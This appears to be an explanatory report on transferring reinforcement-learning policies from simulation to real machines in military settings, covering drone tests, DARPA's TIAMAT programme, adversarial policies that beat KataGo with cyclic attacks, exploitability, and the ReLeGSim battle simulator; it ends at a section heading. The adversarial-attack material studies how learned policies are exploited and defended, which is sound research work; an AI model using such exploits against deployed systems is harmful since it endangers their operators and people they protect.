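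After the flight, the team fed each recorded state and command into the simulator and compared its prediction with what the drone did next. Over one step of 0.01 seconds, the typical horizontal error was 9 millimetres in position and 0.07 metres per second in velocity. A velocity error of that size adds less than a millimetre of position error in one step, so most of the position error must have another cause. One possible cause is a timing error, since a drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 9 millimetres in just under 2 milliseconds.

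This comparison checks the simulated physics but not the simulated opponent. In a larger simulated arena, a pursuer trained with the same method caught a hovering target only 20.7 per cent of the time, while one that flew straight at the target caught it every time. The trained pursuer probably did badly because its opponent in training had always tried to escape.

### The same controllers in simulation and on hardware

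In the most direct comparison, Agyei and colleagues gave five controllers the same task in simulation and on a real Crazyflie quadcopter. The drone had to rise to 0.5 metres, then to 1 metre, then return to 0.5. Four controllers were trained with reinforcement learning. The fifth, LQI, was a conventional controller calculated from a model of the drone.

They measured accuracy with a time-weighted tracking error, which multiplies the height error at each moment by the time elapsed and adds up the results. An error of 10 centimetres after 20 seconds counts twenty times as much as the same error after 1 second. A drone that keeps drifting or oscillating when it should have settled therefore gets a higher, worse score.

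| Controller | Error in simulation | Error on the real drone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQI (conventional) | 37.1 | 53.4 | +44% |
| DDPG | 39.3 | 63.1 | +61% |
| TD3 | 33.9 | 50.1 | +48% |
| TD-MPC2 | 47.6 | 58.7 | +23% |
| PPO | 60.3 | 55.2 | −8% |

According to the paper's own figures, this error rose by 35 to 60 per cent for only three of the controllers, allowing for rounding, although the text gives that range for all of them. TD-MPC2's error rose by less, and the policy trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) had a slightly lower error on the real drone than in simulation.

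The error rose about as much for the conventional controller as for two of the learned ones, so the gap in this test was not unique to reinforcement learning. All five controllers relied on a very simple model that treated the drone as a mass moving up and down. The model left out sensor noise and airflow around the propellers.

The simulator also exaggerated the differences between controllers. The best and worst scores were 26 points apart in simulation and 13 on the real drone, and PPO rose from last place to third. TD3 ranked first in both, so a team using the simulator to pick the best controller would have chosen correctly, but a team choosing between PPO and DDPG would have picked DDPG, which was the worst on the real drone.

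## DARPA's TIAMAT programme: training on many crude simulators

Agyei and colleagues trained policies on a very simple model of a drone, and the policies could still fly a real one. TIAMAT (Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies), a DARPA research programme, takes simplification much further. Its researchers aim to train policies in many crude and varied simulators, then adapt them to a real machine within a day.

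DARPA invited proposals for TIAMAT in October 2023, but neither DARPA nor the teams appear to have published any competition results. The best evidence for training on many crude simulators comes from an older experiment with a four-legged robot, and it supports only part of the hypothesis.

### Many simple simulators instead of one detailed one

According to DARPA's *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies*, developers usually train military systems in the most realistic simulator they can build, which can take months or years. The policy may still fail when its surroundings change, such as when a drone moves from a dense city to a coast.

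In DARPA's *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023), programme manager Alvaro Velasquez blames overfitting, in which a policy learns peculiarities of its simulator that do not exist in the real world. A policy that has to succeed in several different simulators cannot rely on the peculiarities of any one of them. Crude simulators also run faster, so the policy gets more experience in the same time.

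Domain randomisation has a similar purpose, but it usually varies the parameters of a single simulator. TIAMAT's simulators can also differ in what the policy observes, which actions it can take and what its goal is. The hypothesis does not rule out high-fidelity simulation, and Noorani and colleagues propose combining a limited amount of it with the crude simulators.

The approach is inspired by large language models, which became flexible by training on very diverse material. The comparison is imperfect because language models learn from text that people wrote about the real world, whereas a simulator contains only what its programmers put in, and many programmers may leave out the same things.

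### Why a day matters

Air forces plan much of their flying with a daily air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions. Noorani and colleagues argue that training in a detailed simulator takes too long to fit a 24-hour planning window. Suppose an enemy moves a new type of air defence into an area. If a policy took five weeks to train against it, as long as Heron's dogfighting agent took, 35 daily orders would go out before the policy was ready.

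Training isn't always this slow. Swift's first round took 50 minutes, and *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports that some robot policies that once took days to train now take minutes on a consumer graphics processor. For such tasks, building a simulator of the new situation and checking the trained policy may take longer than the training, and crude simulators would reduce only the time spent building the simulator.

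### Semantic anchors

A policy can carry knowledge from one simulator to another only if the two have something in common. Noorani and colleagues use the term "semantic anchors" for concepts that keep their meaning across environments. Doors, for example, vary in appearance but all provide access. Traffic laws, logical rules and physical principles can also serve as anchors. DARPA's military example is rules of engagement, which state when a force may fire.

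Engineers first describe a task using only the concepts that matter to it, a step called abstraction. Semantic anchors link those concepts to each simulator. The policy trains across the simulators and then adapts to the real setting, which Noorani and colleagues call abstract-to-real transfer. Engineers then use the real experience to refine the crude simulators, as Kaufmann's team did with Swift's flight data. Refinement can change the concepts as well as the simulators' parameters. For example, if a robot gets stuck in mud, engineers might divide "ground" into "firm ground" and "mud".

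A simple mission rule shows how an anchor could work. A drone may fire only at a vehicle it has identified as hostile, and only when no civilian vehicle is within 200 metres of that target. The table applies this rule in two invented simulators.

| | Grid simulator | Flight simulator |
|---|---|---|
| World | Squares 100 metres across | Continuous positions and a simulated camera |
| Actions | Move one square or fire | Set throttle and control surfaces, or fire |
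| "Identified as hostile" | Drone is next to a square marked hostile | Camera software has classified the vehicle as hostile for two seconds |
| "Civilian vehicle nearby" | One is within two squares of the target | One is less than 200 metres from the target |

The two simulators have different observations and actions, but both can use the same finite automaton, a set of stages with rules for moving between them. The mission begins in the "searching" stage and moves to "identified" when the drone identifies a hostile vehicle. If the drone then fires at that vehicle with no civilian vehicle nearby, the mission moves to "complete". Any other shot moves it to "violation".

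Suppose that a policy trained in the grid simulator completes 60 per cent of missions from the searching stage and 90 per cent from the identified stage. Engineers can use these figures as the values of the two stages, with 1 for completion and 0 for a violation. In the flight simulator, the reward for changing stage is the new value minus the old one:

- identifying the target earns 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3;
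- a permitted shot earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1;
- a forbidden shot after identification costs 0.9.

The policy must still learn to fly the drone, but these shaped rewards guide its learning. Noorani and colleagues cite earlier work that used automata to transfer policies between grid worlds, a much smaller step than moving from a grid to a real aircraft.

The rule can fail when the software that applies its terms makes a mistake. If the camera software mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher, the automaton moves to "identified" and counts the shot as permitted. An anchor can therefore keep the rule constant and still leave a large sim-to-real gap in deciding what is hostile.

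One TIAMAT team, at the research institute SRI, hopes to make such concepts more robust by defining objects according to their function. In SRI's *Teaching machines to learn like humans could help autonomous systems*, a stack of rocks can count as a chair because someone can sit on it. Team leader Susmit Jha gives the military example of a bombed building, where doors and shelter no longer look as they did in training. Function is a less reliable guide to whether something is hostile, since a lorry can carry either food or ammunition.

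*Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) applies a related idea to computer networks. It explains that simulators of cyberattacks differ in their observations and actions, so a policy built for one doesn't work in another. But most of them represent the same sequence of attack stages, known as the kill chain, and the paper uses those shared stages to transfer policies between simulators.

### Training for the worst plausible conditions

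A policy cannot learn from shared concepts how the real world will differ from its simulators. The University of Central Florida (UCF) received $1.2 million from TIAMAT for an 18-month project on this problem by George Atia and Yue Wang. They use distributionally robust training, which looks for a policy that does well under the worst conditions the designers consider plausible.

Domain randomisation maximises the average return J_w(policy) over simulator parameters w drawn from one distribution, p. Robust training considers a whole set U of possible distributions and looks for the policy that maximises

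the lowest value, over every p in U, of the average J_w(policy) with w drawn from p

In the earlier missile example, turning 4 seconds before impact gave the best average when 5 per cent of missiles required a turn at 5 seconds. Suppose the designers think the true share could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent, with the remaining missiles still divided equally between 3 and 4 seconds.

| Turn begins | Average if share is 0% | Average if share is 20% | Worst case |
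|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s before impact | 95 | 76 | 76 |
| 5 s before impact | 85 | 88 | 85 |

Robust training therefore produces a policy that turns at 5 seconds. If the designers had set the upper limit at 8 per cent, the worst case for turning at 4 seconds would have been 87.4, and the policy would have turned at 4 seconds instead. The result depends on how much uncertainty the designers allow for.

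*Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) develops guarantees for this kind of transfer. The basic argument is short. Let L(policy) be a cautious estimate that is never higher than the policy's real return, and choose the policy with the highest L. If L underestimates the best real policy by no more than e, then

J_real(chosen) ≥ L(chosen) ≥ L(best) ≥ J_real(best) − e

The chosen policy therefore falls short of the best one by at most e. Designers can build such an estimate from an upper limit on how far the real conditions differ from the simulated ones. Engineers may be able to set that limit for a robot's motors by measuring them, but not for an enemy's behaviour.

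### Evidence that detail can hurt

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) tested whether more realistic physics produces better navigation policies. A four-legged robot had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building without a map, using a depth camera and an estimate of its own movement. Once a second, the policy set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds.

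The team trained policies with two kinds of physics. The simple version moved the robot directly to wherever the chosen speeds would take it. In the detailed version, a walking controller converted the speeds into joint forces, and the simulator calculated the body's movement and contact with the ground 240 times a second.

The team first compared the policies in simulation, using three robot models and two simulators, Habitat and iGibson. Policies trained with simple physics usually did better than those trained with detailed physics, even when tested with detailed physics. For the A1 robot, policies trained in iGibson succeeded 62.1 per cent of the time after training with simple physics and 24.2 per cent after training with detailed physics.

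One reason was that the simple simulation ran faster. In a longer comparison in Habitat, three days of training in the simple simulation gave the A1 policy about 500 million steps of experience, while seven days in the detailed one gave only 50 million. The policy trained in the simple simulation scored 12 percentage points higher, even when tested in the detailed one.

Overfitting was another cause. An A1 policy trained with detailed physics in Habitat succeeded in 49.8 per cent of tests there but only 22.3 per cent with detailed physics in iGibson, even though both simulators use the same physics engine. The experiment does not show how much each cause contributed, which matters because faster computers could supply the missing experience but would not fix the overfitting.

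The team then tested policies on a real Spot robot in a furnished office lobby. For each type of training, three policies each attempted the same five routes, making 15 runs. The team also ran the same routes in a simulated copy of the lobby, which the policies had not seen in training.

| Training | Success in simulator | Success on real robot | Gap, in percentage points | Average collisions counted on real robot |
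|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed physics, Habitat | 60% | 40% | 20 | 41.2 |
| Detailed physics, iGibson | 20% | 67% | −47 | 12.9 |
| Simple physics, Habitat | 93% | 100% | −7 | 3.1 |

The team counted a collision whenever the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle, and Spot's safety system prevented actual impacts. Policies trained with detailed physics often chose low speeds and got stuck around obstacles. The iGibson policies did much better in reality than in simulation. Truong and colleagues say the simulated walking controller could be unstable at high speeds when the real one was not, so in this respect the added detail made the simulator less realistic.

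Fifteen successes in 15 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 80 per cent, and repeated runs on five routes are weak evidence of performance in other buildings. The advantage over the Habitat policies with detailed physics is convincingly large, but the advantage over the iGibson ones is less certain.

The team also took 6,000 measurements of the difference between Spot's commanded and actual speeds and added matching random errors to the simple simulator. With each version of this correction, all 15 real runs succeeded, and a measure of path efficiency rose from about 83 per cent to 88 or 89 per cent. A simple simulator with a little real data therefore worked better than one with detailed but inaccurate physics.

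The experiment supports leaving details out of a simulator when another part of the system can handle them. Spot's manufacturer supplied a working controller, so the policy did not need to learn to walk. Lockheed's L-29 agent had a similar advantage because it commanded headings, speeds and altitudes.

The study by Truong and colleagues tested only part of TIAMAT's hypothesis. Each policy trained in one simulator rather than many, and only the robot's movement was simulated crudely. The training buildings came from more than 1,000 detailed scans of real interiors. Truong and colleagues write that high-fidelity simulators are essential for tasks such as low-level walking control and dexterous handling of objects.

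Later work makes that exception less clear-cut. The Canadian study *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* trained a quadruped to walk in a simple simulation with domain randomisation, and the robot then walked on various real terrains, including a facility that imitates the Moon's surface. But a simple simulated landscape can still include careful physics for the legs, so the result does not show that a walking policy can do without a reasonable model of how its feet meet the ground.

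### The robot and racing tests

DARPA divided TIAMAT into two 18-month phases, each with a competition. Phase 1 covers transfer between simulators, and phase 2 covers transfer to real machines. DARPA originally planned to reduce the number of teams from six to three after the first competition. The programme grew, and Noorani and colleagues count 14 teams, although they name only 13 lead institutions.

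In the first competition, teams receive several basic simulators, including Habitat, which Truong's team used, and MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The organisers then introduce unfamiliar indoor and outdoor simulated environments. Each team has an hour to explore and to adjust its system before the system receives a new task. One possible task is to search a disaster site and report the location of every injured person in a blue shirt.

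The second competition uses a real Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, at an undisclosed location. Teams get eight hours to practise on the terrain and adjust their systems, whereas a military unit might have no chance to rehearse on ground that an enemy controls. The organisers also plan to compare performance on the real robot and in a matching simulator, which would measure the sim-to-real gap directly.

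The proposed measures include adaptation time, the accuracy of reported locations and how closely the objects found match those requested. Software can represent each object as a list of numbers and score how similar two lists are, so a robot that finds a mug instead of a wineglass might earn partial credit. This scoring suits a household search better than a decision to fire, because confusing two similar vehicles could kill civilians. The published plan for the quadruped tests includes no enemy and no test of rules of engagement.

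The racing tests focus on control at high speed. The Indy Autonomous Challenge (2024), a non-profit that organises races between driverless cars, announced in October 2024 that it would provide a test platform for TIAMAT over three years. Teams can test their software in low- and high-fidelity simulators, and software that works there is then tested on real AV-24 racing cars. This follows the usual progression from simple to detailed simulation and then to real tests, rather than going directly from crude simulators to the track.

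If phase 1 began about the time of that announcement, it would have ended in spring 2026, and phase 2 would run until autumn 2027. No public result yet shows that a team has met the main goal of transferring a policy to a real machine within a day. There are also no published scores for the simulator competition or measurements of how much real experience has improved the crude simulators.

Other activity connected with the programme does not fill this gap. In July 2026, the Indy Autonomous Challenge (2026) announced a September race for nine university teams at the Laguna Seca circuit in California, but did not link it to TIAMAT or promise a comparison with simulation. TIAMAT helped fund *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), but it concerns robots that a person controls remotely with help from software.

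### What every crude simulator leaves out

Like domain randomisation, training on many simulators can prepare a policy only for differences that at least one of them represents. For example, if none of the simulators includes jamming of satellite navigation, training produces the same policy whether or not the enemy uses jamming on the real battlefield.

Robust training has the same limit unless its set of plausible conditions includes the effects of jamming. A policy could still adapt if it encountered jamming during its practice hours, but an enemy has good reason to save a new jamming method for the real attack. Omitting an effect matters less if that effect does not change the best action, or if another part of the system handles it, as Spot's controller handled walking.

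The combat aircraft flown so far offer little support for skipping detailed models. Before flight, developers tested the Have Remy agents and Centaur in simulators of their aircraft and put the ACE agents through hardware-in-the-loop tests. They relied on detailed simulators to find faults before risking an aircraft, and crude simulators cannot reveal faults that depend on physics they leave out. These examples do not prove, however, that a policy has to learn in a detailed simulator.

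DARPA is also investing in detailed models. In February 2026, it released the solicitation for *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (2026). According to Nominal (2026), a company supplying the programme's data systems, CyPhER Forge aims to cut the number of required test points by a factor of ten. It would use digital twins, simulations that engineers keep matched to a particular real system using test data. The programme is for testing rather than training, so it does not contradict TIAMAT. A policy could learn quickly in crude simulators and then be tested in a detailed one before flight, but it would be ready within a day only if the detailed model already existed.

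## Go programs beaten by opponents they never trained against

Unlike TIAMAT's simulators, which are crude and leave out parts of the real world, a simulator of the board game Go can be exact. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to control the larger area. A program can reproduce these rules completely, and there are no sensors, delays or aerodynamics to model. If a policy wins in training but then starts to lose, the cause must be the change of opponent, not an inaccurate simulator.

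Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, developed an adversarial policy, which is a program trained to make one particular opponent fail. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, even though KataGo was playing well above the level of the best humans and the adversarial policy loses to amateurs.

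The idea came from simulated robots. In one task in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), a humanoid robot had to cross a finish line while another tried to stop it. A normal opponent stopped it 47 per cent of the time. An adversarial opponent won 86 per cent of the time without ever standing up, after less than 3 per cent as much training as its victim. Its odd behaviour pushed the victim's network into a state unlike anything in training. Distribution shifts usually happen by accident, but an opponent caused this one, and a military enemy would have good reason to look for one. The robots were not very capable, however, so a stronger policy might still have been immune.

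### How the adversary trained

KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to explore how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move, and more visits make it stronger.

Wang and colleagues' adversary could feed any position into KataGo's network and read the output, but it could not see the network's weights. KataGo's policy stayed fixed throughout. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

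The adversary began with a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game against full-strength KataGo, the team started with early versions and moved on to later ones as the adversary improved. They then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

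A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary exploited this by tricking KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took about 20 GPU days (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for one day), or 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. When the researchers forbade early passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

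They repeated the attack on the patched program. The second adversary needed 2,223 GPU days, 14 per cent of KataGo's training, which would take about 22 days on 100 processors. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last result is consistent with a true win rate of about 58 to 84 per cent. Search clearly helps KataGo, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, while a policy that flies an aircraft has a fraction of a second to choose each action.

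### A ring of stones

The second adversary exploited what the team calls a cyclic pattern, described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo misses its many chances to save the ring. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

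People can learn to use the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have used cyclic attacks to beat several other leading programs.

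Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo, described a similar method for beating AI in August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). In this method, the player makes messy, foolish-looking moves and the AI follows along until its position collapses.

The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine used the same idea to beat Leela Zero, even when it used 100,000 visits per move. The adversary had learned how to beat KataGo, but a person who understood why the tactic worked could adapt it to a different program. A military tactician who studied an adversary's simulated fights might be able to adapt its tactics in the same way.

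### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much an ideal opponent can gain against a fixed policy:

exploitability = best opponent's average score − value of the game

The best opponent knows the policy and chooses the best response to it. The value of the game is what that opponent would score if the policy played perfectly. Murphy averages the opponent's gain above this value over both sides of the game, which makes no difference when the sides are identical.

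If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the value of the game is 0, because nobody can gain on average against a player who chooses each move a third of the time. A policy might instead play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
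| Paper | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | +1/4 |
| Scissors | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |

The best response is to play paper every time. Mixing in other moves would lower the average score, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25, or 25 points every 100 games. But a player who always chooses paper loses every game to one who always chooses scissors. Similarly, the adversary that beats KataGo loses to amateurs.

A high win rate against a training pool puts no limit on exploitability. Suppose that 98 of the 100 opponents in a pool always play scissors and two always play paper. Training will favour a policy that always plays rock, which wins 98 per cent of its games against the pool. But an enemy who always plays paper will beat that policy every time, so its exploitability is 1, the highest possible. In general,

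lowest score against any opponent ≤ average score against the pool

From the pool result, the designers can conclude that the worst case is no better than the average they measured, but not how much worse it could be.

Self-play improves on training against a fixed pool of opponents because new opponents can learn to exploit old habits. Idealised self-play converges on a policy that nobody can exploit, but *SUB-PLAY* (2024) points out that a finite amount of training doesn't guarantee this. The leagues used to train air-combat agents don't remove the problem either. *FightLadder* (2024) compares training methods in fighting video games. Among the policies tested on one side of the screen, the one trained in a league had the highest rating, but a new opponent trained specifically to beat a frozen copy of it won 94 per cent of the time. The paper still concludes that leagues can make policies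 more robust.

That test is the usual way to estimate exploitability. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that once one player's policy is fixed, it becomes part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the best response. The result is only a lower bound, because training may miss the best response. If perfect play would give each side half the games, the 97.3 per cent result means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 47 percentage points. The test also takes a lot of computation. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes training 27 separate opponents to plot a single curve of exploitability over time.

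### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against one of the updated networks even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days. It won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different cyclic attack.

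In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
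| Hand-written positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from taking a stone back. Training this adversary took only 6 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

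For the second defence, the team alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The defender played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. In each round, it soon learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against that attacker, and it kept its defences against earlier ones. But the ninth attacker won 42 per cent of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits.

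A separate adversary had never played the intermediate versions and used less than 5 per cent as much computing as the defender. It won 81 per cent of games when the defender's search used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The ninth attacker's results show that a little more search did not make the defender safe, but a tester who had tried only the separate adversary might have concluded that it did. Failing to find a weakness in a policy is therefore poor evidence that it has none.

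KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board starting from small neighbourhoods, and its developer suggested that this might make large rings hard to recognise. To test this, the third defence used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program that Tseng and colleagues trained this way reached the level of top human players but still lost 78 per cent of games to a cyclic attack. The team now suspects that self-play itself is the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

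Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer networks in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 recorded games of the original adversary, the probability of a successful attack fell from 70.44 per cent with a purely convolutional network to 23.91 per cent with the mixed one. But an adversary in a recorded game cannot change its tactics. KataGo's developers had also stopped the original adversary, only for a retrained one to beat their program, so the mixed network needs to be tested against a retrained adversary before it can be called robust.

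Tseng and colleagues had expected a robust policy to be easy to build in Go. The programs play far better than people, each player has a limited set of legal moves, and beginners can learn to defend against the cyclic attack. An enemy on a battlefield has many more options. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but the results for robots and fighting games suggest that the problem extends beyond Go.

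### Tests on military policies

Published tests of military policies are less demanding than the attack on KataGo, and all those described here took place in simulation. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) describes the closest equivalent, in which three generations of policies were trained for uncrewed combat aircraft. Each new generation learned by fighting a pool of earlier ones, and the third won the sample fights against them. Training can therefore produce an opponent that beats an existing air-combat policy. But the third generation was meant to be a better fighter in general, so the experiment does not show how easily a weaker but specialised opponent could win. The paper also notes that a newer policy may do worse against a particular opponent because it trains to do well against the whole pool.

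In *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024), a policy trained against one scripted opponent fought eight variants of it from 400 random starting positions. It came out ahead against all of them, but its results fell sharply against some. The results depended most on whether the opponent used its height-protection routine, because the policy had learned to take advantage of that routine to win. An enemy could exploit this habit by flying without the routine, which would remove one of the policy's best ways to win. Gavin's pursuit drone had a similar weakness, since it seldom caught a target that hovered.

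In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), attackers altered the information reaching a learned commander in StarCraft II, which led it to choose worse actions and lose the battle. In a war, an enemy would have to corrupt sensor data or communications to do this, whereas an adversarial policy only has to behave in an unexpected way.

### Could an enemy get enough practice?

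KataGo's attackers could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of it. An air force facing a new enemy fighter has no such copy, and it can't try thousands of tactics because it may lose a pilot each time one fails. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the need to interact with the victim among the main limits on existing attacks, but proposes avoiding this by acting through neutral third parties.

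The enemy would also face a sim-to-real gap. A trick learned against a simulated aircraft may fail against the real one, whereas an attack on KataGo works the same way in a real game as it did in training.

Lack of access therefore protects a policy well if it flies rarely and over friendly territory. It protects cheap drones used in large numbers much less, because the enemy sees them every day and can recover the wreckage. If the onboard computer survives and its software is readable, the enemy may be able to run the policy in a simulator. Pelrine's results suggest that even a copy of a similar system might be enough, as long as people can understand the weakness and adapt the tactic. Once one unit finds a simple trick, it can teach the others.

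### Varying and updating the policy

A force could keep several policies and choose between them at random. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat a policy that always plays the same move, but can't exploit a random choice between "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" before each game, because the three policies have different weaknesses. Several Go programs from different developers were all vulnerable to the cyclic attack, so a mixture of them would still have been vulnerable. Military policies trained in the same simulator could also share weaknesses.

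Variation can still spoil an enemy's preparation. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with a two-stone head start. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that KataGo's unusual second move in the first game made a month of Shin's preparation useless, and Shin lost. But he won the next two games and the match, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

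Updating a policy can stop a known attack, often with relatively little computing. In the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues nevertheless think the balance favours the attacker, who needs only one weakness while the defender has to remove them all. In a war, the quicker side would have the advantage. After 500 GPU days, or five days on 100 GPUs, the separate adversary was winning over 60 per cent of games at 256 visits. A force that could update its drones every few days might keep ahead of an enemy with that much computing, but it would have to retest each update before using it.

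The military would also have to notice the problem. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning gave almost no warning of its defeats, so a fleet with a similar flaw might report no problems until it began losing aircraft. Commanders would then have to work out that the losses had a common cause.

### People have weaknesses too

Human tactics can be exploited too, and software can learn to do it. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trained partly against players built to imitate common human mistakes. Banger said that the software in the AlphaDogfight match took advantage of habits pilots form by following training rules. A learned policy that can be exploited could therefore still be the better choice if it is harder to exploit than the pilot or operator it replaces.

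But people can change their approach during a fight, as Banger did, while KataGo's fixed network kept losing to the same strategy. People also differ from one another, so a trick that fools one pilot may not fool another. A trick that works on one drone may work on every drone running the same policy, which is a reason to be more cautious about a large fleet than about a single aircraft.

An enemy who exploits a policy may have to fight badly in other respects. *SUB-PLAY* notes that adversarial policies sacrifice general ability in order to beat one particular victim. For example, a pilot who flies strangely to confuse a drone may be an easy target for a human wingman. Forces therefore have a reason to use learned policies alongside people, or alongside other policies with different weaknesses.

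## Testing ground-war plans with learned commanders: the German ReLeGSim work

ReLeGSim simulates land battles in which learned policies command the companies of a battalion. Airbus Defence and Space and the German armed forces use it to study how software could test operational plans. A staff officer draws a plan on a map, a policy carries it out in many simulated battles, and the results show where the plan tends to fail. The policy stays in the simulator, and the commander receives only the results, as advice.

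Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2025) describe the latest version in *Advancing Military Decision Support*. The US Army Research Laboratory has trained similar learned commanders on a different simulator. Both projects trained and judged their policies only in simulated battles.

### How a plan becomes a test

The user draws attack arrows, places units and sets objectives. Each attack can be main, supporting or suppressing, and can go round the left or right flank. The user also decides whether units may call for fire support, such as artillery. The policy decides the rest, including when each company moves and which enemy the artillery should hit. Möbius and colleagues call the policy an "intelligent executor" of the plan. The opposing side also has a plan, but follows it strictly.

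Planners could script both sides instead. In *AI-Based Military Decision Support Using Natural Language*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2022) explain that a scripted enemy seldom behaves as a real one would be expected to, so disruptive outcomes rarely occur. The same criticism applies to the 2025 set-up, where the enemy is rather predictable because it cannot depart from its plan.

The software repeats the battle from varied starting conditions and reports how often the mission succeeded, how many units were lost and how long it took. Heatmaps show where units moved and fought. Running many simulations to look for patterns is called data farming. A faster statistical model estimates the results while the user is still editing the plan, and the software then runs the full set of simulations to check the final version.

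### The map, the units and the orders

ReLeGSim builds its maps from real elevation data and satellite images, then divides them into cells, each with a terrain type such as forest or road. The attacker must capture an area within a time limit, and the defender must hold it. In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023), each side has up to ten companies, usually eight for combat and two for reconnaissance. Both sides can call on artillery, attack helicopters and aircraft, which can take up to 15 minutes to have an effect, so the policy has to plan ahead.

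The policy observes the battle in three forms:

- a picture of the terrain, which was 64 by 64 cells in the 2023 version;
- tables of its own units, the enemy units it knows about and the available fire support;
- a short list of general facts about the battle.

The policy receives no information about enemy units that its own side has not found. In the 2022 version, a second network had full information about the battle, but it was used only during training, to estimate how well the battle was going. The policy could therefore learn from accurate estimates without relying on hidden information when it gave orders.

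One network commands all the units on its side. For each order, it chooses a company, then an action, then any details the action needs. The actions are to wait, move, take up a defensive position, observe or request fire support. A mask removes impossible orders, such as a request to fire on an enemy nobody can see.

The team tried two other designs first. The original policy chose from 58,000 possible actions at every step. The 2022 policy wrote orders of up to eight words from a vocabulary of 125. It needed about 38 per cent as much experience as the original to reach its first goals, but scripted software now handled the details of each order, so the comparison was unequal. Eight words from that vocabulary can form about 6 × 10^16 sequences, most of them meaningless, and the team eventually abandoned the approach.

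### Why the plan became a mask

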